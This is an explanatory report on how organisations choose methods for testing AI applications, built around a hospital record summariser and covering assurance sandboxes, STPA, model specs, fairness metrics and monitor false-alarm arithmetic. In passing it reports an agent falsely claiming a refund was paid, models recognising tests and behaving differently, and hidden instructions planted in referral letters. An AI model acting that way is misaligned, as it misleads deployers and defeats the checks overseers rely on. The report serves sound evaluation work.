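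In the pilot, deciding what to test took much of the available time. Most of the tests were small, with a few hundred cases each. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is good evidence of how organisations design tests but cannot show which designs found the most faults.

### The sandbox and the starter kit

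IMDA and the foundation made the pilot a continuing programme in July 2025. According to the OECD's database entry, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. The application must add to what the organisers know. Taking part does not amount to regulatory approval.

The sandbox and the starter kit have both broadened the range of risks. The draft kit that followed the pilot covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. Version 1.0, which IMDA published in January 2026 after consulting more than 60 companies, added bias in decision making. The OECD's list for the sandbox includes the draft's four risks plus effects on safety and health, lack of human oversight and breaches of regulations, but it omits bias. A deployer that works from only one list could miss a risk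 that appears only on the other.

Both lists began with applications that produce text. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has since adapted the approach to agents, which can also take actions. Its *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) uses the example of a customer service system. A chatbot might invent a refund policy, while an agent might pay the wrong refund or claim to have paid one when it had not. The institute recommends asking which risks the existing safeguards don't cover and which would appear if those safeguards failed. The hospital, for example, would ask what happens if the automatic allergy check stops working and nobody notices.

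### Working back from the harm

IMDA's five risks are mostly ways an application's output can go wrong. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts instead from the losses an organisation wants to avoid. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

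The analyst first names the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital, one loss is injury to a patient, and one hazard is that a patient receives a drug they are allergic to. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. The doctor controls the treatment by prescribing, and the summary is part of the doctor's feedback about the patient.

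Next, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe because someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, a doctor might prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient, or leave out a necessary drug because the summary wrongly lists it as a current prescription. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen and derives requirements that would prevent it.

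The doctor might prescribe penicillin because the summary omitted the allergy, an error that an ordinary accuracy test could find. But a summary that matches the record could also mislead. If the record's allergy field is empty, a hurried doctor may take an empty "Allergies" heading in the summary as confirmation that the patient has none. Or a nurse may have recorded the allergy after the tool generated the summary.

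The hospital can derive two requirements from these scenarios: the summary must distinguish "no known allergies" from "no allergy information found", and it must update when the record changes. To test both requirements, a tester can blank the allergy field in some records, add an allergy to others after the tool has produced a summary, and check what the doctor would see. A test that only compared summaries with fixed records could miss both problems.

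STPA takes time and training. It doesn't estimate how often a hazard will occur, so the hospital would still have to rank the hazards it found. It also depends on an accurate picture of how people work. If the analyst doesn't know that receptionists read summaries to patients over the phone, the analysis will leave out whatever could go wrong on those calls.

### Harms that nobody listed

Any needs assessment can miss a harm that nobody thought of, and people can stop looking once they have a standard list. In its example of a medical chatbot, IMDA suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts may matter less because only staff use the application. That reasoning would be risky for the hospital's summariser. Only staff use it, but people outside the hospital write the referral letters it reads, and any letter could contain a hidden instruction. IMDA does recommend a small test even for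 risks that seem minor, which might catch this.

The UK government's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* treats searching for unintended behaviour as a separate principle from matching the depth of testing to the risk. A deployer could reserve some of its testing time for people to explore the system without a script, then add what they find to the list of things to test for in the next round.

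Deployers may also rank highest the risks they already know how to measure. In the pilot, the AI Verify Foundation recorded inaccuracy as a risk for 15 of the 17 applications and inadequate transparency towards users for only one. The foundation's explanation, that most of the applications summarised documents or extracted information from them, is plausible. But accuracy is also easier to measure than whether users understand what they are dealing with, so the counts fit both explanations. An organisation could guard against this by having its staff rank the harms before anyone proposes a metric. If a harm drops down the list after metrics are proposed, someone should have to explain why.

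Incident data help with both problems, because an incident can reveal a harm that nobody had listed or knew how to measure. The hospital's existing reports of medication errors would show where doctors already miss allergies and provide a rough baseline for judging the tool. Once the tool is in use, cases where doctors ignored or corrected a summary would also help.

Public data on AI incidents are less developed. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists sharing incident information as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Incident reports are also skewed towards faults that people notice, since a doctor who never learns of an allergy cannot report that the summary left it out.

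Experts in the field can correct a metric that looks right but isn't. The foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which may mean that the source supports every statement in a summary or only that it contradicts none of them. If a summary says a patient tolerates aspirin and the patient's record never mentions aspirin, the summary fails under the first meaning but passes under the second. A doctor would see at once that the difference matters. But experts' time is scarce, and access to them was a problem in four of the pilot's use cases. The foundation thinks organisations underestimate how much expert time testing requires.

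Outside testers can share what they know about failures in other organisations. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, an account of a pilot test for Singapore Airlines, argues that third-party testing uncovers blind spots. Resaro sells such tests, and the pilot did not compare what outside testers found with what the deployers would have found themselves. NIST's framework also provides for consulting the communities that a system affects. For example, a patient whose records are split between two surnames may know of a failure that neither the doctors nor the testers would think to look for.

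## How far do stated principles and stakeholder agreement settle the choice?

A needs assessment gives the hospital a ranked list of harms. To decide how to test for them, it may consult its published values or look for a method that every department will accept. Published values rarely single out a method, because many tests can serve the same value. Seeking agreement does produce a decision, but the hospital may simply end up with the method that has the fewest opponents.

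### What the developers' documents require

Several large developers publish documents on how their models should behave, so the model inside the hospital's summariser already comes with stated principles. These documents indicate the aims of a developer's alignment training, and parts of them also affect which methods will work.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. In one example from the Spec, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may take account of the person's earlier mention of wanting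 predictable hours, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

To test this, a deployer could use an LLM judge to check 500 conversations for a stated assumption. It could also have an expert read 20 of them and decide whether the statement was clear, or have researchers ask users afterwards what the model had assumed about them. An assumption mentioned in the last line of a long answer might satisfy the LLM judge even though most users miss it. The value of human agency is a reason to run all of these tests, but it doesn't help the deployer choose among them.

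OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so a deployer cannot assume that the model it rents behaves as the Spec describes. When OpenAI announced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it also released prompts for testing how well a model follows the document. The hospital could run these prompts, but they would not test for missing allergies.

The blogger thezvi says in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values are "frequently in conflict". More importantly for deployers, he also notes that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects, such as unwanted changes to files, from the level it reserves for itself to one that users can explicitly override. This may make little practical difference, since users could already authorise a good deal. But a deployer that wants a firm limit on side effects would be wise to enforce it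 through permissions and monitoring.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released for consultation in September 2026, has more direct consequences for methods. It requires Microsoft's own models to accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and to fail a task rather than break a rule. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the draft also bars models from communicating in ways people cannot understand, either in their chain of thought or with other AI systems. This rules out a model that reasons in a private code, however well it performs. It also keeps one kind of runtime monitoring possible, because a deployer can check a model's reasoning only if a person or another system can read it.

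Microsoft has started to turn the draft into tests. Its evaluation programme divides each of 15 basic behaviours into attributes that a grader can score. In one scenario, a model has to stop a file transfer without reversing the completed steps, which is specific enough to test. Other parts of the draft are much vaguer. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists among the consultation questions whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to evaluate. InfoCom adds that Microsoft regards how to measure human wellbeing as an open problem and expects some of the 15 behaviours to conflict.

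Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its draft AI code of conduct. According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, the company calls the code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives cannot ensure alignment without continuing evaluation and testing.

Thezvi contrasts Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more weight on character, with OpenAI's rules of action. The January 2026 version of the constitution prioritises not undermining human oversight and includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. A tester can check a prohibition by counting violations. Good judgement is harder to test because each case needs its own assessment, so a deployer that cares about it will probably need expert review or an LLM judge with detailed written criteria.

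The clearest instructions to deployers come from contract terms. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, which is separate from the Humanist draft, requires customers who build on the company's AI services to take measures to detect fraudulent behaviour by users and to put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs. A hospital or vendor that uses those services must therefore do some form of runtime monitoring, but it still has to work out which faults matter in its own application.

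### One principle, many measures

An organisation that starts from a principle will find many published measures for some principles and very few for others. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and sorted them under 11 ethical principles. Fairness had 367 measures, transparency 167, privacy 112 and trust 84, while the other seven principles shared about a tenth of the total.

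Rismani and colleagues traced a chain from each measure to a possible harm. A measure quantifies an attribute of one part of the system, and that attribute can move into a hazardous range, which can lead to harm. With a loan system, for example, the part is the output and the attribute is how approvals are distributed across groups. The hazard is that one group gets fewer approvals, and the harm is that people in this group go without credit.

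Many measures cover only the beginning of the chain. Of the 791 measures, 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, and only 25% looked at how people interact with the output. Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone empirically tracing a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. Some measures in the review come closer, such as how often users accept a system's suggestions. That measure would be relevant to the hospital's worry that doctors will stop checking the record.

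Only 213 of the measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed what threshold would be appropriate. The hospital could therefore adopt a published measure of transparency and still not know whether its summariser had passed.

The counts cover only papers from January 2017 to August 2023, before most organisations had built anything on a large language model, and the researchers had to use judgement to sort measures by hazard and harm. The counts also don't show whether any of the measures is good. Still, with 367 measures of fairness, it is hard to argue that there is one obvious way to check for it.

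Two of these measures, disparate impact and treatment equality, can disagree about the same system. Disparate impact is essentially the impact ratio that MIND Interview used in the Singapore pilot, and a common rule of thumb sets its minimum at 80%. Treatment equality compares the groups' ratios of false negatives to false positives. In lending, a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults.

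Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans at an invented bank:

| Group | Would repay | Approved | Refused but would have repaid | Approved but default | Ratio of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 20 | 5 | 4 |

The disparate impact ratio is 45/50, or 0.90, so the tool passes the 80% rule, but it fails treatment equality badly. For every bad loan it approves in group B, it turns away four people who would have repaid, compared with one in group A.

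The tool can also have equal error ratios across groups but fail the 80% rule. If only 30 people in group B would repay, it might approve 30 people, 10 of whom default, and refuse 10 who would have repaid. The error ratio is then 1 in both groups, but disparate impact falls to 30/50, or 0.60, which is below the required 0.80.

A bank that had promised "fairness" could report a pass in either case by choosing the convenient metric. To choose honestly, it would have to decide which worries it more, shutting a group out of credit or making mistakes that favour one group, and its principle does not settle this. The available data also push the bank towards disparate impact, which it can calculate from its own decisions. It can only estimate treatment equality, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

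The wording of a company's principles is an even weaker guide to which tests it runs. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website up to July 2025. Only 16 contained any form of the word "ethics", while "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Wilfley and colleagues see this as a narrowing of how OpenAI talks about ethics. They may be right, but a company can test for bias under the heading of safety, so word counts don't show which tests it ran.

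### The option nobody rejects

If principles allow several methods, stakeholders have to choose among them, and they often have different priorities. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 13 held workshops or other discussions to reach a shared understanding of evaluation, and 10 struggled to agree on its aims. An interviewee who worked on legal software said his employer cared most about avoiding hallucinations, while the vendor, the users and the technical staff each had other concerns.

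A researcher at a large company that makes case management software called a meeting to establish what her team meant by evaluation, and found that they were "talking about completely different things". The designers, product managers and technical staff meant the user's experience, while she and the AI engineers meant something else. Colleagues dismissed relevance as a criterion because they thought it too hard to measure. The team eventually chose "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents support an answer. It was the idea that the product managers understood best and that her colleagues were "rejecting the least".

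Measuring groundedness is useful because it should catch invented facts, but it cannot replace measuring relevance. If the hospital's summariser reported a broken wrist from 2009 and left out a penicillin allergy, every statement in the summary could still be grounded. The team may have had no practical way to measure relevance, which would make its choice reasonable. But nobody seems to have chosen groundedness because it would find the faults that mattered most to users.

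A rule for reaching agreement can produce this result without anyone intending it. In an invented example, three departments at the hospital rate expert review, red-teaming (also called adversarial testing) and an automated groundedness score from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent).

| Method | Engineering | Legal | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Red-teaming | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
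| Groundedness score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The hospital has a rule that no department may rate the chosen method below 3. The product team rated expert review below 3 and the lawyers rated red-teaming below 3, so the hospital chooses the groundedness score, although it has the lowest total rating and nobody thinks it is the best.

Requiring more departments to agree makes a demanding method less likely to be approved, but doesn't affect a method so bland that nobody objects to it. Suppose each department has a 20% chance of objecting to a demanding method, independently of the others, and a single objection blocks it. The method's chance of approval is 0.8³, or about 51%, with three departments and 0.8⁶, or about 26%, with six.

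Adding up the scores would avoid this outcome, but engineering may be rating how many faults a method finds, legal how easily the hospital could defend it, and product how long it takes. A total of 11 would then combine three different qualities, and the tie between expert review and red-teaming would mean very little.

A veto can also be right. The lawyers may have rated red-teaming at 2 because the plan would copy real patient records to an outside firm without a legal basis, and engineers' enthusiasm should not outweigh that. Or they may just dislike having a written record of faults. The rating is the same in both cases, so the hospital has to ask for the reason. If the problem is the patient records, using invented ones would solve it. If the product team objects that expert review takes three weeks, the doctors could review only records with allergies. Either change might raise a 2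 to a 3 and allow the hospital to consider a stronger method again.

Agreement also depends on who argues well. Ten of the practitioners in the study by van der Maden and colleagues had to campaign inside their organisations for evaluation to happen at all. The researcher from the groundedness team described the work as "95% communication" and thought good communicators won in the end. Persuasive advocates may therefore get poor methods adopted as well as sound ones.

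### What experts and affected people add

The hospital's doctors know things about a bad summary that no department head does. Most research on how teams use such knowledge relies on interviews, but *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) draws on direct observation. In 2025, one of the researchers spent 12 weeks inside a team at a private American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching, and recorded 70.8 hours of observations. The experts were consultants from the university's teaching centre.

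The experts wrote example conversations for the chatbot to learn from and helped develop the criteria for judging its answers. When the team could not get enough material from them, it used data augmentation, which generates variations on a small set of examples. The experts also helped grade the answers, as the team combined their views with the developers' judgement and scores from an LLM judge.

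The experts tired of repetitive tasks, and some struggled to design criteria because they knew too little about AI. They also worried about putting their professional knowledge into training data. They took part anyway, mainly because they trusted the institution, shared the project's aims and wanted to influence a tool for their own colleagues. A hospital could probably count on similar goodwill from its doctors, but an outside vendor might have to pay experts to take part.

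The study covered one small team at one university, and the researcher was a member of it. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that criteria written with experts catch more faults than criteria written without them. It does show what expert involvement requires, which a committee can easily overlook when it lists "expert review" as an option. In a broader review, Deng and colleagues similarly found that companies increasingly bring in users and domain experts but often have trouble working with them.

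People outside an organisation may also weigh the values themselves differently. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, a 2022 paper by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, surveyed 743 people representative of the US population and 175 AI practitioners, among others. On average, the practitioners rated responsible AI values as less important than the public did, and they emphasised different ones. Among the public, women and Black respondents rated these values as more important than other groups did. If the hospital's committee consists of engineers and managers, its priorities may differ from those of the patients.

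OpenAI got a more reassuring result when it compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the document and that OpenAI changed some parts where they did not. The two findings are compatible because people can approve of most of a document and still disagree about which of its values should come first. That order matters when an organisation can afford to test for only two or three of them.

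Both surveys covered values or behaviour rather than testing methods, which seems a sensible limit on what to ask the public. Patients can tell the hospital that they would rather wait longer for a summary than risk a missing allergy, but few could say whether 300 test records are enough to reveal such omissions.

### Agreement between organisations

Organisations can also agree on methods with each other through standards and codes. A shared standard saves each hospital from inventing its own, and a vendor would find it harder to dismiss than one customer's preferences. But the participants have to accept a common text that suits all of them.

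At Congress's direction, NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework over about 18 months, through requests for comment, workshops and two public drafts. More than 240 organisations contributed. The framework is meant for every sector. It recommends starting with the most significant risks, but doesn't specify which methods a hospital should use or how much risk it should tolerate. If an early draft had named a particular test, everyone it didn't suit would probably have objected.

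Consensus may not be the main cause of this vagueness. A framework for banks, hospitals and weapons laboratories could hardly name one test for all of them, even if a single person had written it. Specific tests also go out of date faster than general advice such as starting with the worst risks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a narrower subject, the duties of developers under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the work through three drafts, with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the European Commission did not publish the final code until 10 July. That left developers who wanted to follow it only about three weeks to prepare before their obligations took effect on 2 August.

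The code gained wide acceptance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, which applies to the most capable models, is more specific than NIST's framework. It calls for open-ended testing and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluators. But it lets developers choose whichever methods suit the model and the risk, and gives examples such as benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks.

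Deployers benefit from the code indirectly. Its transparency chapter commits developers to documenting their models for companies that build on them. The hospital's vendor still has to design tests of the summariser, but it should have more information to work from.

A company working alone can move faster. The Indian Express reports in *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* that Microsoft's draft took five to six months. The company consulted experts, held focus groups with members of the public and then allowed six weeks for comments. Even so, it does not expect the revised version to guide the development of its models until 2027. Microsoft also decides which comments to accept, so competitors and regulators have less reason to treat the final code as their own.

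### Why agreement still matters

Van der Maden and colleagues treat building agreement as part of evaluation. Without it, people in the same team can measure different things and produce results nobody can use. The interviewee who worked on legal software gave the example of a technical score rising from 80% to 95%. Engineers would regard this as an achievement, but nobody could say what it meant for users.

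A test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, so a weaker method that people trust can be worth more than a stronger one that they ignore. Suppose one method finds 90% of the summariser's serious faults, but the vendor disputes the findings and fixes only 40% of those faults, which removes 36% of the total (0.9 × 0.4). A second method finds only 60%, but everyone accepts it and the vendor fixes 80% of what it finds, which removes 48%. On these invented figures, the hospital should choose the second method.

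This is a good reason to care about acceptance, but only if acceptance leads to action. In the groundedness case it apparently did not. The researcher who brokered the agreement was the interviewee who could not get a plan for what to do about a score of 0.5. Her colleagues had agreed on a measure, but not that a bad score would change anything.

The hospital can find out which kind of agreement it has before running any tests by having the departments write down what they would do if the summariser missed 1%, 5% or 10% of recorded allergies. If the product team would release it regardless, its support for the method means little. If the doctors would refuse to use the tool at 1%, the hospital needs a method that can detect a fault that rare, and a groundedness score is not enough.

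## By what criteria can methods be compared?

Once the hospital has decided to look for missing allergies, it needs selection criteria, which are grounds for preferring one method to another. They fall into three groups. Effectiveness is how well a method finds the harm, feasibility is whether the hospital can carry it out, and acceptability is whether the people who depend on the result have good reason to rely on it. For the summariser, the criteria lead to questions like these:

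| Group | Criterion | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Construct validity | Does the test measure what matters, or something easier to count? |
| | Detection rate | What share of the missing allergies does it find? |
| | False-alarm rate | What share of the good summaries does it flag? |
| | Coverage | Which harms, patients and kinds of record does it reach? |
| | Resistance to gaming and evaluation awareness | Could the tool do well on the test and badly in the clinic? |
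| Feasibility | Cost | How much does it cost to set up, and then to run? |
| | Delay | Will the result arrive before doctors start using the tool? |
| | Skills | Can anyone at the hospital run it and interpret the result? |
| | Data | Are there enough records that contain allergies? |
| | Access | Does it need logs or prompts that the vendor withholds? |
| Acceptability | Independence | Does the tester gain from a good result? |
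| | Intelligibility | Can doctors and managers understand the result well enough to act on it? |
| | Legal standing | Is the test lawful, and would a regulator accept the result? |

### Effectiveness

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. It is harder to achieve for broader qualities. *VERA-MH* (2026) presents a safety test for mental health chatbots that covers only suicidal thoughts, because a test that claimed to cover mental health in general could lead to exaggerated conclusions. A test can also be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, a test of whether clinical summaries are accurate doesn't show whether they save clinicians time, since clinicians may still check every line. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) separates the accuracy of clinical summaries from practical benefits such as time saved.

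A valid test must also give similar results whoever scores it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists assessed the safety of language models on mental health. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to the lack of a precise enough definition of safety in that setting. Disagreement between scorers can also distort comparisons over time. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that interviews job candidates and found that two reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores levelled off, although the agent was improving.

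The detection rate is the share of real faults that a method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither rate is enough to judge a method by itself, since a monitor that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same false-alarm rate. If one monitor catches 90% of harmful cases with 5% false alarms and another catches 80% with 1%, a buyer can't tell which is better until someone adjusts the second monitor's threshold so that it also flags 5% of harmless cases.

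Coverage is the range of harms and situations that a method can reach. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that the useful question about a safety evaluation is which claims it establishes. If testers hide instructions in typed referral letters and a hospital's AI summariser ignores them all, the hospital has learned something about typed letters but little about scanned ones. Low coverage limits the value of a high detection rate. A method that looks for only half of the serious faults, and finds 90% of those, finds 45% of all serious faults.

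A tool can also pass because someone, or the model itself, has adapted to the test. The vendor might tune the summariser to the hospital's 300 test records, or the model might recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Records for a patient named "Test Patient" would make the test easy to recognise. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends using game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, to examine whether a safety argument still holds when the system may be acting strategically.

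### When harm is rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% can be far too high if very few cases are harmful. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 chatbot conversations are harmful. A monitor with a 90% detection rate catches 90 of these. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so under 1% of its 10,089 alarms are real.

In general, if a proportion π of cases is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

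share of alarms that are real = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Improving the detection rate barely helps here, while reducing the false-alarm rate helps a great deal:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
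| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Overall accuracy would be a misleading way to compare these monitors. The monitor in the top row classifies 99.0% of conversations correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit the usefulness of software that detects intruders in computer systems, because intrusions are rare. In his example, a small installation produces 1,000,000 log records a day, and two intrusions leave traces in ten records each. If the software flagged all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 of the others, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore such alarms. He had no experiments from computer security to support this,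 but research on the operators of power stations and other plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Buyers can easily miss the problem because test sets often contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than real use does. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) had language models look for covert manipulation in other models' answers. When half of the answers were manipulative, 82% of GPT-4.1's alarms for one type of manipulation were correct. By the formula above, that share would fall to about 19% if one answer in 20 were manipulative. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful actions, reports results for a realistic rate of harm, which is more useful to a buyer.

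The false-alarm rate can change from one group of users to another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless messages from one public collection of chats. At the same settings, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from another collection. In the example of a million conversations, that would mean roughly 20,000 to 36,000 false alarms.

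Even so, a monitor whose alarms are mostly false may be worth having. Someone who read 10,089 conversations at random would expect to find one harmful case, whereas the monitor's alarms contain 90. If catching a harmful conversation saves an amount G and each false alarm costs L, acting on alarms pays when the share that are real exceeds

L / (G + L)

If G is $1,000 and L is the $5 it takes someone to read a conversation, the break-even share is about 0.5%, so the monitor in the example is worth using. This assumes that the reader is still paying attention after ten thousand alarms. If the monitor cuts off the conversation instead of sending it to a reader, L includes the harm to a user who needed an answer, and the break-even share could be much higher. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates break-even points for a case in which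 a false alarm does little harm, because it only makes a model reconsider a step in its reasoning. In some conditions the monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve the results.

### Feasibility and acceptability

The hospital can compare how much work the methods take more easily if it separates setting up a method from running it. Checking 300 summaries against the records at 20 minutes each would take doctors 100 hours, once. Having doctors check all 2,000 summaries a week at two minutes each would take about 67 hours every week. The one-off test would take more time in the first week but none after that, unless the tool changed and the hospital had to repeat it.

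How much delay the hospital can accept depends on how quickly its summariser changes. Zhang and Esposito estimated that, after about five weeks, unrecorded changes in the interviewing agent could be as large as the biggest change they had seen between versions. They call the estimate imprecise, and another system might change faster or slower. But if the hospital's summariser changed at that rate, a two-month test could be out of date before anyone read the report.

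Independence often conflicts with access. The vendor can inspect the most but wants to make the sale. An outside firm may have less to gain from a good result but also less to inspect, and if it depends on vendors for repeat business, it too has a reason to please them. NIST suggests checking whether testers have the independence, standing and resources to do their job, and whether the testing process rewards them for finding risks.

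Intelligibility matters because someone has to act on the result. Legal standing covers the lawful basis for using patients' records, any duty to use a particular method, and the hospital's ability to show what it tested and why. A regulator or a court may ask for this evidence, perhaps years later.

### What a test is worth

A method's value depends on how much it reduces the hospital's expected loss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the summariser has a serious fault, which would cost $1,000,000 if the hospital released the tool without noticing. Without a test, the expected loss is 10% of $1,000,000, or $100,000.

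A test finds the fault 70% of the time, and repairing it then costs $200,000. If there is no fault, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and each one costs $50,000 in delay and investigation.

| What happens | Probability | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fault and the test misses it | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 | $1,000,000 | $30,000 |
| There is a fault and the hospital repairs it | 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 | $200,000 | $14,000 |
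| There is no fault but the test raises an alarm | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | $50,000 | $2,250 |
| There is no fault and no alarm | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 1 | | $46,250 |

The test reduces the expected loss by $53,750, so it is worth running at any price below that. Unlike in the chatbot example, the detection rate matters most here, because the fault is fairly likely. Raising the detection rate by ten percentage points would be worth $8,000, while raising the false alarm rate by one point would cost only $450. If the chance of a fault were 1%, the test would be worth just $3,125.

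If the hospital would release the tool whatever the test found, the test is worth nothing. Similarly, Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no gross value if repairs cannot depend on its result. This supports the advice in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it.

The same arithmetic explains why feasibility and acceptability cannot make up for ineffectiveness. A test that raises an alarm for 5% of faulty tools and 5% of sound ones gives the hospital no information, so it cannot improve any decision about the tool. If the test were free, the hospital would only avoid losing money on it. The test would be no better at finding a missing allergy if it were also independent, easy to understand and acceptable to a regulator.

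An ineffective test might still benefit the hospital by satisfying a contract, but that does nothing for the patients. The test could even harm them if doctors who hear that the summariser has passed stop checking the records. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that, in theory, information can have negative value only if people fail to make the best use of it, because they can always ignore it.

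An effective method is also worthless if the hospital can't run it or can't lawfully do so. A method can therefore fail on any of the three groups of criteria, but only its effectiveness can benefit patients. Once several methods are effective enough, the hospital can reasonably prefer one that is slightly less effective but faster, or one whose findings the vendor will accept and fix.

### Published lists of criteria

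EU law provides a similar order. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider when a regulator may require the developer of a general-purpose model to carry out an evaluation. The evaluation must first be suitable, which means it reaches a minimum level of effectiveness. They suggest judging this by whether it reflects real conditions, detects meaningful changes in performance, relates closely to the risk and follows sound measurement practice. They consider the burden only after suitability. The burden consists of the resources needed and how far the evaluation intrudes on the developer's business. The evaluation must also be necessary, which means no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. Finally, the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

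One comparison looks at the cost and effectiveness of three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, points the model to the vulnerable code. Failure despite this help suggests that the model lacks the ability, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most cases and appears to cost the most. Each test is the cheapest way to reach some level of effectiveness, so none makes the others unnecessary.

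In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) announce nine criteria for deciding who should build an evaluation, and eight have numbered headings. Four of these concern the risk: the expertise it requires, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and whether the people building the evaluation have an incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the model access it requires, the cost of development, the technical skills needed, and how easily others can verify that the evaluation works.

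A government applies these criteria in two steps. It first identifies who is capable of building the evaluation, then asks which of them is most suitable, considering speed and independence. If a capable candidate's interests conflict with the public's, the government should ask whether it could detect a bad evaluation. For evaluations of instructions on advanced biological weapons, which may need classified information, Thurnherr and colleagues favour government bodies. For evaluations of help based on public information, they suggest funding outside organisations and possibly requiring AI companies to build evaluations that others can verify.

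The hospital could use the same two steps. Its vendor, its own doctors and an outside firm might all be able to build a test for missing allergies. The vendor is probably the fastest and the least independent. But if it hands over the test records and the summaries, the doctors can check a sample of its results, which makes the conflict of interest less serious.

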